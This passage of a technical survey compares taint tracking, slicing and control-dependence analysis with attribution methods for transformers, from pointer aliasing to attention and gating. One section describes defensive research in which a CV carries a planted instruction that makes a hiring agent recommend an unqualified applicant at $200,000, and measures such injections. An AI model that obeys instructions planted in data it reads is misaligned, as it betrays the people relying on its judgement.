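| djpeg | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| mutool | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| xmllint | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| objdump | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
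| strip | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| size | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

With the gradient method, the F1 score rose by 20 points on average and by more than 30 on djpeg. All of the gain came from reporting fewer false dependencies. The method found fewer real dependencies than taint tracking on every program, so an analyst who must not miss a flow may still prefer taint tracking.

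This is partly because the method sets a derivative to 0 when computing it would require following a different branch. It would therefore miss the effect of `b` in the example program, as plain taint tracking does. On average, the method takes only about 3% longer to run than taint tracking.

Neutaint did very badly in this comparison, with F1 scores between 0.004 and 0.12. But when Ryan and colleagues repeated Neutaint's own test of finding the most influential bytes overall, it scored 64.3% and their gradient method scored 43.8%. Neutaint learns from many runs and the gradient method uses one, so Neutaint is better at ranking bytes by overall influence but worse at identifying which byte affects which branch.

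### Measuring flow through a language model in bits

Štorek and colleagues address taint explosion by replacing the yes-or-no label with an amount of information. They take a span of the prompt, such as a sentence, and add a small amount of random noise to the embeddings of its tokens. Geometric information flow (GIF) is the number of bits that somebody who sees the model's next token learns about the noise. It is zero if the noise has no effect on that token.

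The exact value is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they use a bound:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

τ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. J is the Jacobian, a table of gradients that gives the change in the model's last hidden state for a small change in each entry of the embeddings. W turns the hidden state into a score for each possible token. F turns changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities, and depends on the current probabilities p through F = diag(p) - ppᵀ. M therefore says how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to each direction of noise.

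Suppose there is one direction of noise and two possible tokens, and one unit of noise changes the difference between the tokens' scores by 2. Then M = 4p(1 - p), where p is the probability of the first token. M is 1 when both tokens are equally likely, but only 0.004 when the first token has a probability of 99.9%.

Their main example is an agent that screens job applications. Its instructions require at least five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. The applicant has two years of JavaScript, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the planted instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text. Plain taint tracking would have labelled all three. The numbers depend on how much noise the analyst adds, so their ranking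 is more informative than their absolute size. Štorek and colleagues also rely on rankings in their experiments.

GIF was tested on six open-weight models and three sets of agent tasks, two with planted instructions and one with private data that could leak. The test was whether the number of the 50 highest-ranked tokens that belonged to the planted or private text separated runs with a violation from the others. On AgentDojo, one of the sets with planted instructions, GIF ranked a run with a violation above one without in 91% of comparisons, compared with 84% for an attention-based method. A simpler gradient method, which uses only the score of the token the model chose, reached 90%, so most of GIF's advantage over attention comes from using gradients at all. On leaks of private data, GIF reached only 75%.

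Influence alone does not show that something is wrong, since an agent summarising an email should depend on it. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the highest-ranked spans to a second language model, which decides whether to allow the action. Given only the top three spans, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 given the full record on both sets with planted instructions, at less than 1/81 of the cost. The ranking can also come from a different model. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the inputs of a model 200 times its size, the final F1 score changed by at most 0.7 points.

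### What a local guarantee leaves out

Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their bound does not underestimate the flow, up to an error that shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. The proof covers only small changes to the embeddings of one prompt, not replacing a word, removing a sentence or using a different prompt. It also does not limit the error at any fixed noise level. Adding or removing a planted instruction is usually a large change, so the guarantee usually does not cover it.

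In one of their examples, an agent turns private notes into a public comment and leaves out a home address. GIF does well here, assigning the address zero flow, while the attention-based method still gives it 9%. However, Xu and colleagues prove that a flow near zero does not show that an input is irrelevant. In their counterexample, an input u gives one token a score of 20u and another a score of 0. At u = 1, the model is almost certain of the first token, and the gradient of its log-probability is about 0.00000004. Yet changing u to -1 makes the model choose the other token. The gate in the example network has a milder form of the same problem at `b` = 4.

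Such confident answers are common. In the data of Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave all tokens other than its top choice a combined probability of less than 1% for one in five outputs. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked an input that the answer used above an unused one in 49% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model. Adding up the flow into the first 32 output tokens raised this to between 63% and 75%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GIF, because Xu and colleagues count any input that determines the answer as used, whereas GIF measures sensitivity to small changes. Their definition is probably more useful for deciding which labels an answer should carry.

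Their own tool, Sightline, is closer to taint tracking. They prove that small changes in an input can reach a later token only through attention to that input, so attention weights can serve as graded taint edges. But a head may attend to an input without using it, and its output may cancel another head's. Sightline therefore records how much each head attends to each input and trains a simple classifier to predict which inputs the answer used. The training labels are those that three other language models agreed on. On the most confident outputs, Sightline ranked pairs correctly 91% to 96% of the time.

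Xu and colleagues then set the classifier's threshold so that it misses about 1% of real dependencies. At that setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the false labels that plain taint rules would produce, while GIF removed at most 12% with the same permitted miss rate. The miss rate is an average over many programs, and it is guaranteed only if new programs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

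## Resolving addresses: pointers and attention

A program often computes the memory address it reads from. An analyst who doesn't know the address can't tell which earlier write supplied the value. Attention raises a similar problem, because a head uses the text to determine which tokens it reads. In both cases, the result depends on the content at the chosen location and on whatever determined that location.

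### Aliasing and points-to sets

A pointer is a value that a program uses as an address. Suppose `p` and `q` are pointers:

```
1   store 5 at address p
2   store 9 at address q
3   r = the number at address p
```

If `p` and `q` hold different addresses, `r` is 5 and line 3 depends on line 1. If they hold the same address, line 2 overwrites the 5, so `r` is 9 and line 3 depends on line 2. Analysts call two pointers to the same location aliases.

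Points-to analysis gives each pointer a points-to set, the set of locations it may refer to. If the set for `p` is {100} and the set for `q` is {200}, the analysis can rule out a dependence on line 2. If the set for `q` is {100, 200}, the analysis has to report both dependences. Larger sets lead to more false dependences.

In a binary, nothing distinguishes addresses from other numbers. An instruction that adds 4 to a register may be increasing a count or moving a pointer to the next element of an array. Balakrishnan and Reps (2004) therefore track numbers and addresses together in *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables*, using a method they call value-set analysis.

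The analysis first divides memory into variables. Compilers usually give each global variable a fixed address and each local variable a fixed offset within the block of memory that a function call uses. These constants appear in the instructions, so the analysis collects them and treats the memory from each one up to the next as one variable. If a function's instructions contain the offsets -44, -40 and -20, and its block of local variables ends at 0, the analysis finds one variable of 4 bytes and two of 20 bytes.

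At each point in the program, the analysis then over-approximates the values each variable can hold, using a range with a fixed step. With a step of 4, the range from 1000 to 1004 contains only 1000 and 1004. A plain range would also include 1001, and a four-byte read from 1001 would combine three bytes of one variable with one byte of the next.

Balakrishnan and Reps demonstrate the method on a small program that fills the two halves of a ten-element array with different values and returns the first element. The instructions use these offsets:

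| Instruction | Offsets it may use |
|---|---|
| Write to the first half | -40, -36, -32, -28, -24 |
| Write to the second half | -20, -16, -12, -8, -4 |
| Final read | -40 |

Only the write to the first half can supply the value of the final read, so the slice leaves out the write to the second half. A slicing tool for C source code would include the whole program, because it treats the array as one variable. An earlier alias analysis for binaries couldn't determine the address of the final read, so its slice would also include the whole program. Another earlier method assumed no aliases, so its slice would omit the write to the first half, which supplies the value.

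Each pass through this loop increases the address by 4, and the general rule that makes the analysis finish would treat the address as if it could grow without limit. The program would then appear able to overwrite its own return address, as in an attack. To prevent this, the tool looks for linear relations between registers. Here the offset is always -40 plus 4 times the loop counter, and the counter is at most 4, so the offset never exceeds -24.

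Value sets also help with the jump tables described earlier, because they limit the values the index can hold. The main drawback was the running time. In 2004, a Windows program with about 108,000 instructions took 50 minutes to analyse.

### Attention as lookup by content

An attention head scores each visible token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key, usually divided by a constant. After the softmax turns the scores into weights, the head returns the weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose a head sees three tokens:

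| Token | Value | Score | Weight | Reversed score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.665 |

The head returns 14.25 with the original scores and 25.75 with the reversed ones. The values are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the difference.

An attention head's points-to set contains every visible token, because no weight is exactly zero. A large points-to set in a program usually reflects the analyst's uncertainty, since each read uses only one address, but an attention head actually reads every token, and a recorded run gives the exact weights.

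### Attention that selects its tokens

Some recent models limit how many tokens each query can attend to, which makes the points-to set explicit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model from the company DeepSeek in which the attention layers select 2,048 tokens for each query. At the model's full context length of 128K tokens, that is one token in 64.

A small component called the lightning indexer makes the selection. As *AttentionIndex* (2026) explains, it has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention. Its score for reading token s from token t is

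I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s)).

Here j runs over the indexer's heads, w(t,j) is a weight computed from token t, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have dot products of 3 and -1 and weights of 0.5 and 2, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention to them.

DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main attention and saw no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous model, which attended to every token. This suggests that a model doesn't need to attend to most tokens in any one layer. But DeepSeek also trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection in place, so the model may have learned to compensate for the tokens it skips.

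According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the selection is the only link between the indexer and the main attention. The paper also lists three GLM-5 models that use the same design. This link is a problem for gradients because changing the indexer's scores has no effect on the output until the selection changes. Suppose the indexer gives the three tokens above scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, and the layer keeps the two highest. With the original attention scores, the output is 12.69. Raising the third token's indexer score to 2.99 changes nothing. At 3.01, the third token replaces the second and the output jumps to 12.38.

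The gradient with respect to the indexer's score is therefore zero on both sides of the jump. Attribution patching and other gradient methods will miss any influence that passes only through the selection. Activation patching can detect this influence only if the replacement value changes which tokens the layer selects. The selection behaves much like the branch on `b` in the example program.

Unselected tokens can still affect the result. The indexer scores every preceding token (*IndexCache*, 2026), and whether a token is selected depends on how its score compares with the others. An unselected token's content can also reach the result indirectly, because each selected token may have attended to 2,048 others in the previous layer. Two such layers could in principle reach 2,048² (about 4 million) tokens, far more than the context holds.

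Later designs make the set harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models for texts of up to a million tokens that compress the stored keys and values before selecting from them. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), this leaves one entry for every four tokens, and each query selects 512 or 1,024 entries. The entry a layer read no longer identifies a single token, just as an analysis that treats an array as one variable can't identify which element was read. Other layers in DeepSeek-V4 compress the text more heavily and read all the entries.

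*Multi-layer Indexer* instead lets a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection, because scanning all the tokens accounts for two thirds of the work of attention at 128K tokens. An analyst then has to examine the earlier layer to find out why the later one read a token. Which tokens are selected may also depend on the software that runs the model, since faster selection methods find only some of the exact top 2,048.

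A model can also specify in its output what it will read. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) divides a long text into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens. The model can select the whole text, only certain chunks, or only its own response so far, and the software hides the rest. To work out how long a company took to go public, for example, the model can look up the founding year in one chunk and the year of the stock-market launch in another, then subtract with both chunks hidden.

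On 15 long-text tasks, this reduced the number of tokens that Gemma-4-31B read by 46%, while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1%. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the reduction was 20% and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.8%. The requests are unusually easy to follow, but they don't fully isolate the chosen chunks, because the model always sees its earlier response, which may contain information from parts that are now hidden.

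### Pointer tainting

An analyst must decide whether to trace only the content that a system read or also what determined the address it read from. Schwartz and colleagues describe two taint policies for this choice. The content-only policy gives a value read from memory the labels of its memory cell, and the tainted-address policy adds the labels of the address.

Suppose a program uses a number from the user as a position in a table, reads the entry there and jumps to it. The table contains only constants, so the content-only policy gives the jump target no taint label. A tool that checks for tainted jump targets would miss that the user chose the destination.

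The tainted-address policy detects this, but it can also raise false alarms. For example, the network tool tcpdump legitimately uses the first byte of a packet to look up the function that prints that type of packet, which would trigger an alarm on every non-trivial run.

Security researchers call the use of address labels pointer tainting. In *Defeating Memory Corruption Attacks via Pointer Taintedness Detection*, Chen, Xu and colleagues proposed tracking tainted pointers to detect memory corruption attacks, including those that leave all jump targets untouched. Other researchers used pointer tainting to study malware, such as programs that secretly record keystrokes. Keyboard software often converts a key's code into a letter by looking it up in a table, so the letter loses its label unless the tracker also passes on the label of the address.

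In 2009, Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting inherently produces both false alarms and missed attacks. If a labelled value helps to compute the address of a record, everything the program reads from that record gets the label, including pointers to further records. Labels can therefore spread quickly through linked data to values that have nothing to do with the keystrokes.

Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis replied in *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) that many of these arguments apply to malware analysis but not to protection against memory corruption. The distinction seems reasonable, because a tool that guards against corruption can raise an alarm as soon as the program uses an attacker's data as a pointer, whereas a tool that follows keystrokes has to keep passing the label on. Slowinska and Bos disagreed in *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010).

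Address labels would be even less selective in a transformer, where every visible token helps determine the attention weights. But ignoring addresses can leave out the most important part of an explanation. A debugging technique avoids this dilemma by keeping the two kinds of dependence separate.

### Thin slicing

Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007), in *Thin Slicing*, start from the complaint that slices of modern programs are too large to read. They divide a slice into producers, which compute or copy the value of interest, and explainers, which show why the producers affect it. A thin slice contains only the producers. Their example, slightly reworded, asks where `v` comes from:

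```
1   x = a new record
2   z = x
3   y = a new object
4   w = x
5   w.f = y
6   if w and z are the same record, run line 7
7   v = z.f
```

Line 3 creates the object, line 5 stores it in the record's field `f`, and line 7 reads it back. These three lines are the thin slice. Lines 1, 2 and 4 make `w` and `z` refer to the same record, and line 6 controls whether the read happens. An ordinary slice contains all seven lines.

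Producers alone sometimes don't explain a bug. In another example, a program puts a file in a list. One part takes the file out and closes it, and another then fails when it tries to read it. The thin slice shows that something marked a file as closed, but not that it was the same file. The programmer can find that out by taking two more thin slices, one for each pointer to the file. Repeating this for every pointer and branch would eventually give the ordinary slice, but programmers can stop as soon as they understand the bug.

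Sridharan and colleagues tested thin slicing by simulating a programmer who starts at the point of failure and inspects the nearest statements first. For 13 bugs, the programmer had to inspect 173 statements with thin slicing and 579 with ordinary slicing, or 3.3 times as many. They also used slices to work out why 22 type conversions in Java programs could never fail. For these, ordinary slicing required inspecting 9.4 times as many statements as thin slicing.

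The larger figure depends heavily on four conversions in one program, the Java compiler. Without them, the ratio for type conversions falls to about 3.0. The comparison also covers only data dependences, because Sridharan and colleagues chose the relevant control dependences by hand and gave the same ones to both methods. Six other bugs were too deeply buried for either kind of slice to help.

Thin slicing leaves explainers out of the slice, but it still needs a precise points-to analysis to match writes with reads. When Sridharan and colleagues used a less precise one, the number of statements to inspect for one bug rose from 25 to 431.

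### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs, which show the linear effects among a language model's active features on one prompt, leave out similar information. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that earlier graphs kept the attention weights fixed at their recorded values to keep the effects linear. These graphs therefore show what the heads copied, as a thin slice would, but not why the heads attended to the tokens they copied from.

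In the three-token example, such a graph would show the tokens contributing 6.65, 4.89 and 2.70 to the output. These numbers are correct for that run, and they accurately predict the effect of changing a value while the scores stay the same. But the graph would not show that reversing the scores raises the output to 25.75.

The omission can make a graph useless. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge shows where the name came from, but not why the model attended to that position.

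Another prompt asks when the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The model chooses B, and the graph traces this choice to the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model identified the correct answer.

Thin slicing works partly because the explainers it omits are usually easy to find. In Sridharan and colleagues' tests, the relevant branches were always close to a producer in the source code. A network has no comparable place to look, so researchers have to compute the explanation separately.

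### Explaining an attention score

Kamath and colleagues do this with query-key attributions. They first approximate the residual stream at each token as a sum of features. An attention score is linear in the stream at the current token and also linear in the stream at the token it reads. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (u_iᵀ W v_j) + other terms

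Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the current token and the other token, u_i and v_j are the features' directions, and W is the head's query-key matrix. The other terms involve biases and whatever the features don't capture. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and their directions give 0.5 when combined with W, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge of the graph, which is difficult when an edge spans several layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can go through one of the heads or skip attention at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore extract features from the stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge involves at most one attention step. But effects through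 the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. The token "Sally" has a feature that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads, which connect first names with the titles before them, add this feature when the name first appears. The model later uses the feature to find the name.

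To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads started attending to the name when the first ones stopped. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

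For the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt requires a choice. It is less clear how the model determines that 1945 is correct. Features for the year and for the end of the war both seem to contribute, but much of the information from other tokens is in the part of the stream that the features don't capture.

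The need to explain attention is clearest with a prompt that asks whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", but if the prompt says "red" instead, it answers "No". In both cases the answer traces back in the graph to fairly similar features at the word "banana", so those features explain little of the difference.

Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't, and each group writes a different signal about the statement. Kamath and colleagues took the prompt about a yellow banana and replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries. Attention shifted from one group to the other, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check additions such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without calculating the total first.

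These experiments use a few chosen prompts, so they don't show how often the method succeeds. The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and a token's weight can fall because another token's score rises. An analyst may therefore need to explain why a head ignored other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.

Another problem is that the features don't capture how rotary position embeddings change the score with the distance between tokens. If a text mentioned several aunts, that distance might determine which name the model repeats. Kamath and colleagues leave this question for later work.

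The number of possible explanations also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, and each important feature must then be explained too. As with thin slices, researchers have to choose when to stop explaining.

### Pointers that models learn

Some models learn to use information in the residual stream much as a program uses a pointer. In one simple case, a narrow channel that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small carries the position of a name rather than the name itself.

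Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate version in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one character believes a container holds. The model gives each character, object and drink an internal marker for its order in the story, such as first or second.

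At the word "beer", the model stores the markers for Bob and the bottle, which together serve as an address. A question about Bob and the bottle produces matching markers, which serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the marker for the drink. This marker is the pointer for a second lookup, which retrieves the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback.

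Patching can distinguish a pointer from the content it refers to. Suppose a researcher replaces the drink's marker with one from another story, where the answer is the second drink, tea. If the marker carried the drink itself, the model would answer "tea". If it is a pointer, the model should answer "coffee", the second drink in the original story. Prakash and colleagues used such experiments to separate the pointers from the words they retrieve.

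## Accounting for control: branches, skipped code and gates

The methods so far follow values as a system copies, combines and looks them up. They miss the effect of `b` on the example program's output, because `b` only determines whether line 5 runs.

### Control dependence, exactly

Ferrante and colleagues define control dependence through post-dominance. One node of a control-flow graph post-dominates another if every path from the second node to the end of the program goes through the first. A node Y is control dependent on a node X if two conditions hold:

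1. Some path leads from X to Y, and Y post-dominates every node in between.
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

The first condition means that one way out of X always leads to Y, and the second means that another may avoid Y.

In the example program, line 6 post-dominates everything before it, because every run ends there. Line 5 does not post-dominate the block with the branch, because the branch can jump past it. The first condition also holds, since an edge leads from the branch to line 5 with no nodes in between. Line 5 is therefore control dependent on the branch. Line 6 is not, even though its result depends on `b`. The branch influences line 6 in two steps, through a control dependence from the branch to line 5 and a data dependence from line 5 to line 6.

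To find these dependences in larger programs, Ferrante and colleagues arrange the nodes in a tree, where each node's parent is the nearest node that post-dominates it. For each edge from a node A to a node B where B does not post-dominate A, they start at B and climb the tree to A's parent. Every node on this path before A's parent, including B, is control dependent on A. In the example, the only such edge runs from the branch to line 5. Line 6 is the parent of both, so the climb ends after one step.

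### A flow through code that never ran

An analyst with the whole graph can follow both steps, but a run with `b` = 4 skips line 5, so data taint gives the output only the label of `a`. Yet anyone who knows the program can infer from an output of 7 that `b` was positive. This is an implicit flow, in which information reaches a value through the choice of branch rather than through copying or arithmetic.

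*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes observable flows from hidden ones. A flow is observable when the branch leads to a write, as when `b` is -1, and hidden when the branch prevents a write, as when `b` is 4. In the paper's example, a program sets a variable to true if the password is "topSecret" and then sends the variable over the network. If the password is "abc", the program skips the write but still sends the variable's initial value, false, which reveals that the password is not "topSecret".

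Chaudhuri (2010), in *Liberalizing Dependency*, connects the flows that data taint does detect with programs that have no branches. If we keep only the instructions that assigned something in the run with `b` = 4, we get this:

```
r1  = a
r2  = b
r3  = 2 * r1
out = r3 + 1
```

In this shorter program, `b` has no effect, so data taint is correct about the recorded instructions. But the analyst wanted to know about the original program.

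An implicit flow through one two-way branch reveals at most one bit of a value, whereas copying the value reveals all of it. The bits can add up over repeated calls. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, describes a function that prints "greater" or "smaller" depending on how a secret number compares with a number the caller supplies. A caller who halves the remaining range each time can find a 32-bit secret in 32 calls. Chaudhuri replies that such attacks seem rare in code that the attacker did not write.

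### Labelling what a branch could have changed

Many tools that track implicit flows keep a stack of labels. When the program branches on a labelled value, the tool pushes that label onto the stack and adds it to everything the program writes. It removes the label when execution reaches the branch's nearest post-dominator, where the paths rejoin. With `b` = -1, the 0 that line 5 writes gets the label of `b`, and so does the output.

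With `b` = 4 the stack doesn't help, because the program writes nothing between the branch and line 6. The tool also has to inspect the skipped code and label every variable that either arm could assign. `r3` then gets the label of `b` in both runs.

Code that a program skips can still leak secrets, because processors guess which way a branch will go and run ahead before they know. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but traces can remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and Spectre attacks recover secrets from those traces. *oo7* (Wang, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) looks for vulnerable code in binaries by passing taint along both data and control dependences and considering both directions of every branch. It found all 15 patterns in a set of Spectre test cases, while Microsoft's compiler, with its own protection switched on, found 2.

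Outside such cases the main cost is false alarms. If a program sets `l` to 1 when a secret is zero and also sets `l` to 1 when it isn't, the rule labels `l` as secret, although `l` is always 1. King and colleagues measured how often false alarms occur in practice. They ran a static checker on six Java implementations of login and encryption functions:

| Kind of flow | Alarms | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
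| Explicit (copying or arithmetic) | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |

Most of the implicit alarms (845) came from exceptions, which are errors that can interrupt the program after it has examined a secret. The checker often could not prove that an error was impossible. For ordinary conditionals, 30% of the alarms were false, which an analyst could probably tolerate. A tool that ignored implicit flows would have missed 145 of the 162 real leaks.

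*A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) shows the same trade-off on running programs. One of its tests replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes, using each character to select a fixed piece of text. The input has 8 characters and the output has 36. Data taint finds none of the 36 real links between them. Tracking every branch finds all 36 but adds 252 false ones, because it links every output character to every input character.

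Part of the problem is that paths can take a long time to rejoin. Hough and Bell give an example of a function that turns plus signs into spaces and stops with an error if it reaches a space in the input. Because of the error exit, the nearest post-dominator of the branch is the end of the function, so when the function processes "Hello+World", the label of the plus sign stays on the stack and is applied to every letter of "World".

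Tracking every branch can make a debugging tool mark far too many inputs. Hough and Bell report that Clause and Orso tried full branch tracking in a tool that identifies which inputs cause a failure, and for one application it marked almost all of the roughly 15 million inputs. Data taint, which ignores branches, did no better in Hough and Bell's own test on five software failures, where it marked only one input character in total.

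### Choosing which branches to follow

A compromise is to pass labels along only some branches. *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) follows branches that come close to copying. According to Hough and Bell, it uses symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must satisfy to follow a given path. It then passes labels along paths that only one input value can reach. For example, if a program outputs a space only when it reads a plus sign, the path taken identifies the input as surely as a copy would. A method by Bao and colleagues follows only branches that test whether two values are equal.

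Hough and Bell's own method also ends a branch's influence earlier and limits how labels build up in loops. It had the best or joint best F1 score in 43 of 48 tests:

| Method | Best or joint best F1 | Tests with false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 23 | 0 |
| Every branch | 3 | 45 |
| Equality tests only | 21 | 28 |
| Hough and Bell | 43 | 2 |

Data taint alone produced no false labels, partly because Hough and Bell chose programs in which it would not.

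None of the selective methods would help with the example program, because they find implicit flows that carry a lot of information, and `b` contributes only one bit. The program's branch tests whether `b` is positive, not whether it equals a particular value, and about two billion 32-bit numbers pass. Hough and Bell's method missed links for the same reason in programs that check whether a character falls within a range.

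Many security tools ignore implicit flows. Staicu and colleagues examined 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems and found that data taint was enough to detect most of the problems. Detecting some privacy leaks also required tracking observable implicit flows. Hidden flows occurred in only five programs, and tracking them revealed no further problems. Tracking implicit flows increased the spread of labels by over 40% and required about 2.5 times as many tracking operations.

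Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cited this study in *Mystra* when they left implicit flows out of a taint tool for JavaScript and Python. They also pointed to a browser tool that tracks such flows and slows programs by a factor of 36.7. Their own tool slows them by a factor of 1.85 and detected 471 of 493 known vulnerabilities. Only two of the 22 it missed were cases where the attacker's text merely selected where the program wrote a constant.

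These findings don't really contradict those of King and colleagues. An attacker who injects commands needs the program to copy text, and data taint follows copies. A login function, by contrast, is supposed to branch on a secret and reveal the result. The JavaScript study also used programs whose problems earlier researchers had discovered, so it may under-represent leaks that only an implicit-flow tool would find.

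### Replacing the branch with arithmetic

Compilers can remove some branches by a technique called if-conversion. The converted program runs the same instructions every time and selects a result at the end:

```
1   r1 = a
2   r2 = b
3   r3 = 2 * r1
4   r4 = 0
5   r3 = r3 if r2 is positive, otherwise r4
6   out = r3 + 1
```

On x86 processors, line 5 becomes a comparison and a conditional move, an instruction that copies a register only if a condition holds. Compilers do this because the processor loses time when it guesses a branch wrongly. It works only for short pieces of code that are safe to run whether or not the condition holds, because the processor now computes both outcomes. For example, a compiler can't simply convert a branch that prevents division by zero.

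`r2` is now an input to line 5 like any other, so the control dependence has become a data dependence. Ferrante and colleagues mention earlier compilers that did something similar by attaching conditions, called guards, to individual operations. The next table compares the results of taint tracking on the original program and the converted one:

| | b = 4 | b = -1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that can change the output on their own | a and b | b |
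| Original, data labels only | a | none |
| Original, with labels for both arms | a and b | b |
| Converted, data labels only | a and b | a and b |

The two programs compute the same function, but data taint gives different results for them, so whether an analyst sees the influence of `b` can depend on a compiler setting. The last column also shows a drawback of the conversion. When `b` is -1, the original program overwrites 2a and clears its label, whereas the converted program still uses 2a as an input to line 5 and keeps the label.

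A transformer's forward pass, one run from input to output, resembles a program in which a compiler has converted every branch into data flow. Every layer runs, and a gate is just a number used in a multiplication. In Chaudhuri's terms, it is already a program without branches, so there is no skipped code through which information could flow unnoticed. An analysis that keeps every edge of the network therefore misses no implicit flow, but it also can't exclude anything, because no run skips part of the network the way a program skips a line.

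### Gates that close and gates that almost close

Some gates do reach zero, such as the ReLU in the ReGLU layers described at the start. The sigmoid never gets there, and neither, for large negative inputs, does the gate in SwiGLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. The table shows the output of the example network with each gate in turn, keeping `a` at 3:

| Gate g(b) in out = 1 + 2a · g(b) | b = 4 | b = -1 | b = -10 |
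|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if b is positive, otherwise 0 (the program) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 6.89 | 2.61 | 1.0003 |
| SwiGLU's gate, b · s(b) | 24.57 | -0.61 | 0.997 |

With ReLU and a negative `b`, the output is 1 whatever `a` is. An analyst can leave `a` out of the explanation for every such input, just as when the program runs line 5. Plain taint rules would still give the output the label of `a`, but a recorded run shows that ReLU returned zero.

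The SwiGLU gate does not allow such a deletion. At `b` = -1 the gate's value is -0.27, so raising `a` lowers the output. An analyst who treats a negative gate input as "off" would miss this sign reversal.

In practice, rounding may remove the effect of an input whose gate value is small. Models commonly run with 16-bit numbers, and in the widely used bfloat16 format the next number above 1 is about 1.008. The sigmoid network's 1.0003 therefore rounds to exactly 1, and `a` has no effect on that run. But if `a` rises to 100 while `b` stays at -10, the exact result is 1.009, which rounds to 1.008, so `a` affects the output again. Rounding can therefore justify ignoring an input only on a particular run, while a closed ReLU justifies ignoring it whatever its value.

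### Features that are missing from the graph

Hidden flows also occur when researchers rewrite the network in terms of features. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues leave out every feature whose total input is below its threshold. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this leaves around a hundred features per token out of as many as 30 million. If something suppressed a feature below its threshold, the graph contains neither the feature nor whatever suppressed it.

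The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it answered that it could not find such a person. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them.

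Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 5 from features that are active for any question. With an unfamiliar name, the total stays at 5, so the feature is active. A familiar name adds -8, which brings the total to -3 and the activation to zero. The graph for Michael Jordan would then show a path from the name to "basketball", but not that recognising the name also stopped a refusal. Similarly, in the run with `b` = 4, the important event was that line 5 did not execute.

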